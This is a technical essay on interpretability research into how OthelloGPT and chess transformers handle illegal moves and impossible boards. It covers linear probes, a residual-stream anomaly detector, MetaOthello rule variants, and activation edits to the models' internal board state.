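They took 800 games and replaced single legal moves with illegal ones, so that the legal and illegal versions shared every earlier move. They then trained linear probes on the residual stream after the sixth layer, at the position where the two versions first differed. On new games, a probe that classified moves as legal or illegal was right 89.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move scores higher than a randomly chosen legal one, was 0.942, compared with 0.5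 for chance. A probe that also had to name the class of violation was right 77.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

These probes test what information the network contains, but they do not test a named circuit. OthelloGPT trained only on legal moves, so it never had to recognise illegal ones, but it may do so as a side effect of computing flips. The network encodes which discs the last move flipped, and every legal move flips at least one, so finding no flips would be enough to indicate an illegal move. This would also help explain why the probe did worst on moves to occupied squares, with an F1 score of 0.64. A disc placed on an occupied square can still bracket a line of opposing discs, so the network may compute flips for it as it would for a legal move.

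The probe may also use simpler clues, because the legal and illegal versions differ in the square played. Late in a game, for example, the squares next to the centre are nearly always full, so a move there is probably illegal. Cao and colleagues found that the probe did no better than chance at separating two legal moves (AUROC 0.49), but this doesn't show how much the square and the move number reveal about legality. A baseline classifier given only those two inputs would measure that.

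They also report that the probe directions for the three classes point away from one another, and take this as a sign that the network separates the classes. This is weak evidence because they subtracted the average of the four class directions from each one, which makes the four sum to zero. Any four vectors of equal length that sum to zero have an average cosine similarity of −1/3, so we would expect mostly negative values whatever the network had learned.

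### Why does an illegal move shorten the next steps?

Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the residual stream moves between one position in the list and the next. If z is the residual stream after the sixth layer and t is the move number, the step length is

d(t) = ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖

They compare this with the average μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) for legal games at the same move number:

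g(t) = −(d(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

The minus sign gives shorter steps higher scores. The detector's final score compares the four steps from move t onwards with the four before it:

S(t) = √2 × [average of g(t) to g(t+3) − average of g(t−4) to g(t−1)]

If the earlier steps are normal in length and the later ones are each half a standard deviation shorter than normal, the score is about 0.71, just above the 0.618 threshold that best balanced missed violations and false alarms.

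To test the detector, they forked 3,923 games at a move between 10 and 34. Each game had up to nine branches: the original move, two other legal moves and up to six kinds of illegal move. The branches differed only in that move. On a balanced sample of 500 games, the detector's AUROC was about 0.68 for illegal moves overall, 0.76 for failed bracketing and 0.60 for occupied squares. The overall figure rose to about 0.75 when they measured the steps in the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the residual stream into many rarely active features.

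The detector is clearly better than chance but too inaccurate to use as a practical alarm. At the threshold above, it caught 66 per cent of violations and passed 68 per cent of legal moves. If one move in a hundred were illegal, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

The detector works because illegal moves tend to produce shorter steps than legal moves, although we might expect a larger change. The lack of flips doesn't seem to explain the shorter steps, because a move without flips changes more labels than a legal move does. When the turn passes, each disc that isn't flipped changes between "mine" and "theirs", whereas a flipped disc stays "theirs".

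In the example above, placing A4 without flips changes ten labels, while a legal move to C5, which flips one disc, changes nine. Flipping three discs anyway changes seven, and ignoring the move and letting White try again changes none. If step length depended only on the number of changed labels, shorter steps would fit these last two responses better than they would fit a general flip rule. But the residual stream contains much more than the board, and the network might encode each disc less strongly after an illegal move. So we can't determine from the sign of the score which response OthelloGPT gives.

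The moves after the fork also cause a problem, because three of the four later steps in the score come from moves that the players chose for a different board. Cao and colleagues warn that these moves play out on "a board that no longer exists". Every game in their file fills all 60 playable squares, so a branch that substitutes an illegal move to an empty square repeats that square later and omits the original one. The legal alternatives have the same problem, which makes the comparison fairer, but the score still combines the effect of the illegal move with that of the mismatched moves that follow.

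In another version, OthelloGPT generated new moves after each fork. More than eight moves later, the branches with an illegal move were as far from the original game as those with a legal alternative, to within 0.5 per cent. By then the branches contained different moves, which could hide any lasting effect of the illegal move, so this result doesn't show that the network had recovered the correct board.

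Detecting a violation therefore doesn't show how the network updated the board. Cao and colleagues did use a board probe to compare single flips with legal moves that left the same disc alone. The probe's "mine" against "theirs" score for that disc differed by about 14 logits (the units of the probe's raw scores). They did not repeat this after illegal moves, but their forked games would make it easy. For each illegal A4 with B4 and C4 occupied, a tester could probe A4, B4, C4 and D4 at every layer, before any later move complicates the result.

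### Can another game's rules supply the right answer?

A move that is illegal in Othello may be legal in a related game, whose rules then determine the board. *MetaOthello* defines each game by a starting board, a validation rule that lists the legal moves, and an update rule that turns one board into the next. Under this definition, a sequence containing an illegal move has no board. The framework therefore doesn't specify the board after an illegal A4 in a single game, although the standard update rule would suggest adding the disc without flipping any others.

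If a network is trained on two games, a move that is illegal in one can be legal in the other and so have a correct resulting board. The variant NoMidFlip has the same starting board and the same test for legal moves as standard Othello (Classic), but it flips only the two outermost discs in a bracketed line. In the sequence C3, C2, C1, B3, A3, Black's last move brackets B3, C3 and D3. Classic turns all three black, whereas NoMidFlip leaves C3 white. White can then play E5 in NoMidFlip, bracketing D4 against C3, but not in Classic. If a network trained on both games is given E5 next, the game must therefore be NoMidFlip, C3 must be white and D4 should now turn white.

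The researchers trained such a network on 20 million games of each kind and tested the reverse case. They took sequences that were legal in both games and added a move that was legal only in Classic. A probe for the game's identity should then give NoMidFlip a probability of zero. The probability came closest to zero in layers 5 and 6 (counting from 1), but the response weakened as the sequences got longer.

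They also tested a specific circuit, made up of the MLPs in layers 4 and 5 and one attention head in layer 5. They steered it on sequences legal in both games and measured how the model divided its probability between moves legal only in Classic and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. Classic's share was 0.48 without steering, 0.68 with steering towards Classic and 0.01 with steering towards NoMidFlip. Disabling the circuit raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.0001 to 0.0115. This is good evidence that the circuit helps select which rules the model applies, but it doesn't show which components compute the board.

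Another variant, DelFlank, removes bracketed discs instead of flipping them and lets players move next to any disc of their own. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 should still be legal in Classic after ten moves. On longer sequences that were legal in both games, probes recovered the Classic board with about 99 per cent accuracy but the DelFlank board with only about 67 per cent. Each game's rules define a board for these sequences, but the network mainly kept the one that was far more likely given its training data. This isn't a failure, because it is a reasonable way to predict the next move.

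Results from a network trained on two games can't show how OthelloGPT handles illegal moves, because those moves are legal in part of that network's training data. But the researchers also trained a network on Classic alone. A tester could give it the E5 sequence and check whether D4 changes. If the network uses a general flip rule, D4 should stay the same, because D4 and C3 are both black and the square beyond them is empty.

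### Editing the network to encode an impossible board

The tester chooses the board when making an edit, so the correct next moves are clear even if no legal game could reach that board. Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits that produced reachable boards and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones, each changing the colour of one disc. At every layer from the fourth to the eighth, they adjusted the residual stream at the latest move until the non-linear probe decoded the new colour.

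They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If the board had ten legal moves, they took the model's top ten predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves that were missing. Nanda and colleagues used the same measure but a simpler edit, adding the linear probe's direction for the new state to the residual stream at every layer. They also erased discs. The table gives the average number of errors:

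| Edit | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, disc flipped | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, disc erased | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each illegal move in the top predictions takes the place of a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.06 errors per board therefore means at most 3 per cent of the unreachable boards caused any error. The lower average for unreachable boards doesn't show that they are easier, since the two sets contain different positions.

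Erasing discs is a stricter test in one respect. In Othello, a square never becomes empty again once played, so the edited board contradicts the move list. If the erased square is a legal move on the edited board, the model has to predict a square that already appears in its input, which no training game required.

This is strong evidence that the model uses the encoded board to choose its moves, but it doesn't distinguish a general flip rule from local rules. Each unreachable board differs from a reachable one by a single disc, and a move's legality depends only on the lines through its square. A board can be impossible as a whole even though each of those lines was common in training, and local rules would then work as well as a general rule.

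A board with an empty centre square would be a better test. The centre squares are full in every training game, so local rules may not depend on whether they are. A local rule could therefore treat a line through the empty square as unbroken, where a general rule would detect the gap. An ordinary probe can't write this board into the network, because it has no examples of an empty centre square from which to learn a meaningful direction.

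### Edits replace the circuit's output

An edit overwrites the board that the network computed from the move list, so a model could make legal moves on every edited board even if its board-state circuit failed on every unusual sequence.

The original circuit can undo the edit. In an example from Li and colleagues, the next layer restored a disc to its original colour after they had changed it. They had changed only the residual stream at the latest move, so attention could still bring in information about the original board from earlier moves. The new colour persisted only after they repeated the edit.

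This also helps explain why the choice of layer matters. Later layers can undo an edit made before the network has finished computing the board, while an edit made too late leaves too few layers to work out the new legal moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* found that edits to a single layer worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no clear effect, although probes read the board there with about 99.5 per cent accuracy. The argument from last-layer probes in chess has a similar problem.

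The most extreme edits replace the whole board. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained his own Othello network on 5 million random games. He took a board from a different game, used the inverse of the probe to calculate a residual stream that would encode it, and overwrote all 512 numbers in the residual stream at the latest move. Even when the new board was unrelated to the move list, the model gave clearly more probability to moves that were legal on the new board. In about 28,000 tests, the replacements worked best at layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6.

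Most of these boards could occur in a real game, but not after the moves in the input, so the test examines conflict between a board and its history more than impossible arrangements of discs. Baldwin went further by trying to place a disc on an empty square, where no one had played. Editing one layer worked almost perfectly, though he gives no average error rate for edits of this kind.

One of Baldwin's experiments does give evidence about how the network computes the board. Instead of changing a disc, he changed the signal for which player moves next. After he edited this signal in layer 1, the later layers recomputed the board from the other player's point of view. The result was mostly correct, but some discs had the wrong colour, and the model gave high probability to two illegal moves. Because the edit changed one input to the board-state circuit and left most of the circuit running,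 it shows that the circuit uses the turn signal, but not which heads or neurons use it. The heads that select every second move probably kept their original pattern, which might explain the wrong colours.

### When an edit changes more than it should

An edit can fail because it produces the wrong board. When Baldwin changed the disc on A1, the probe showed that B2 had changed too, because the directions for the two squares overlapped. The model then gave too little probability to one legal move. This would be an error on the intended board, but it was consistent with the board the edit had produced. The tester therefore has to read all 64 squares after every edit before attributing an error to the model.

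Edits also differ in how well they work. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) tested several kinds on a 12-layer chess model trained on 94 million games, measuring success by the probability the model gave to legal moves on the edited board. Edits based on linear probes succeeded 88 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those based on sparse autoencoders. This gap shows that much of the autoencoder edits' failure came from the method. A tester who had only those edits might have wrongly concluded that the model often does not use its internal board.

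Davis and colleagues also point out that a probe may read the board well but be a poor tool for editing it, because it can rely on patterns that accompany a piece without affecting the model's moves. They scaled each edit to half the length of the normalised residual stream. Much smaller edits had little or no effect, and edits more than ten times as large made the model output nonsense.

The right strength may also depend on the stage of the game. In *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, Davis and Sukthankar (2025) found that the strength should fall exponentially as the input gets longer. A fixed strength could therefore make late positions look harder than they are. To avoid this, the tester can set the strength for each move number on reachable boards, then use the same values on unreachable ones.

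### A chess model that receives the position directly

Giving the model the position itself is another way to separate using a board from computing one. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with about 270 million parameters on roughly 525 million chess positions to output the move that the engine Stockfish ranks highest. The input describes where every piece stands, so the model doesn't need a circuit that tracks the pieces from one move to the next.

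They removed all positions in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the model on these and other unfamiliar boards:

| Boards | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary positions and puzzles | 100% |
| Puzzles with the withheld piece combinations | 99.6% |
| More pieces of one type than at the start | 97.2% |
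| Two bishops on squares of the same colour | 97.6% |
| Starting positions from Chess960, which shuffles the back row | 96.5% |
| Starting positions that normal chess can't reach | 97.0% |
| Two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights | 90.2% |

Pawns can become queens, rooks, bishops or knights, so many of the withheld positions can occur in legal games. Some boards in the last row can't, because a player starts with two knights and eight pawns and can never have more than ten knights.

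In the last row, Black has only a king, which can't give check or pin a white piece, so the 9.8 per cent of moves that were illegal must have come from more basic mistakes, such as moving onto a square occupied by another white piece. On the withheld puzzles, by contrast, all four illegal moves involved a pinned piece, though the model got the other 338 positions with a pinned piece right.

Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the model applies the rules of chess well beyond its training data. Their results support this for most of the boards, but they don't show that a model trained on moves would do equally well, since it also has to compute the position. The edits to OthelloGPT suggest that, for that model too, using an unusual board may be easier than computing one from moves. But the models play different games and differ greatly in size, so their success rates aren't comparable.

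A direct comparison would use two Othello networks of the same size, one trained on boards and the other on move lists. The tester would give the first network unusual boards and the second legal move sequences that lead to the same boards. If only the second network failed, its board-state circuit would be the likely cause. No legal sequence leads to an unreachable board, so the tester would have to edit the second network's internal board state instead, which would bypass the circuit.

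### Are these results only artefacts?

A network's responses to illegal moves and impossible boards may not show how it plays ordinary games. OthelloGPT never trained on either, so nothing in training favoured one response over another, and its behaviour may be an accident of its weights. Some of the edits described above do produce artefacts, such as the unintended change to B2 and the nonsense after oversized edits.

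A claim about a component also applies to unusual inputs if they meet the conditions in the claim. If a neuron responds whenever someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, it should also respond when A4 is illegal. In ordinary games, these conditions often occur together with a capture, so such games may not reveal which of the two the neuron responds to. An illegal A4 can test this because it can meet the conditions without capturing anything. *MetaOthello* similarly warns that good behaviour on inputs where two sets of rules agree reveals little about a circuit that matters only when the rules conflict.

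The objection is weaker for illegal moves than for edits. In the example above, A4 is a familiar token at a familiar place in the list, and every earlier move is legal, so only the combination is new. An edit can produce a residual stream that no move sequence would, so the later layers may respond in ways that never occur in a game.

A tester can check how unusual a named component's input is by comparing its values with those from legal games. If L1N421 receives values in its normal range after an illegal A4 but stays inactive, this counts against the proposed rule. If the values are far outside that range, the inactivity is much weaker evidence about how the neuron works in legal games. The tester should first try legal games with an unbracketed column, since they are less unusual. An illegal A4 would then show whether the neuron still responds when the move captures nothing along any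 line.
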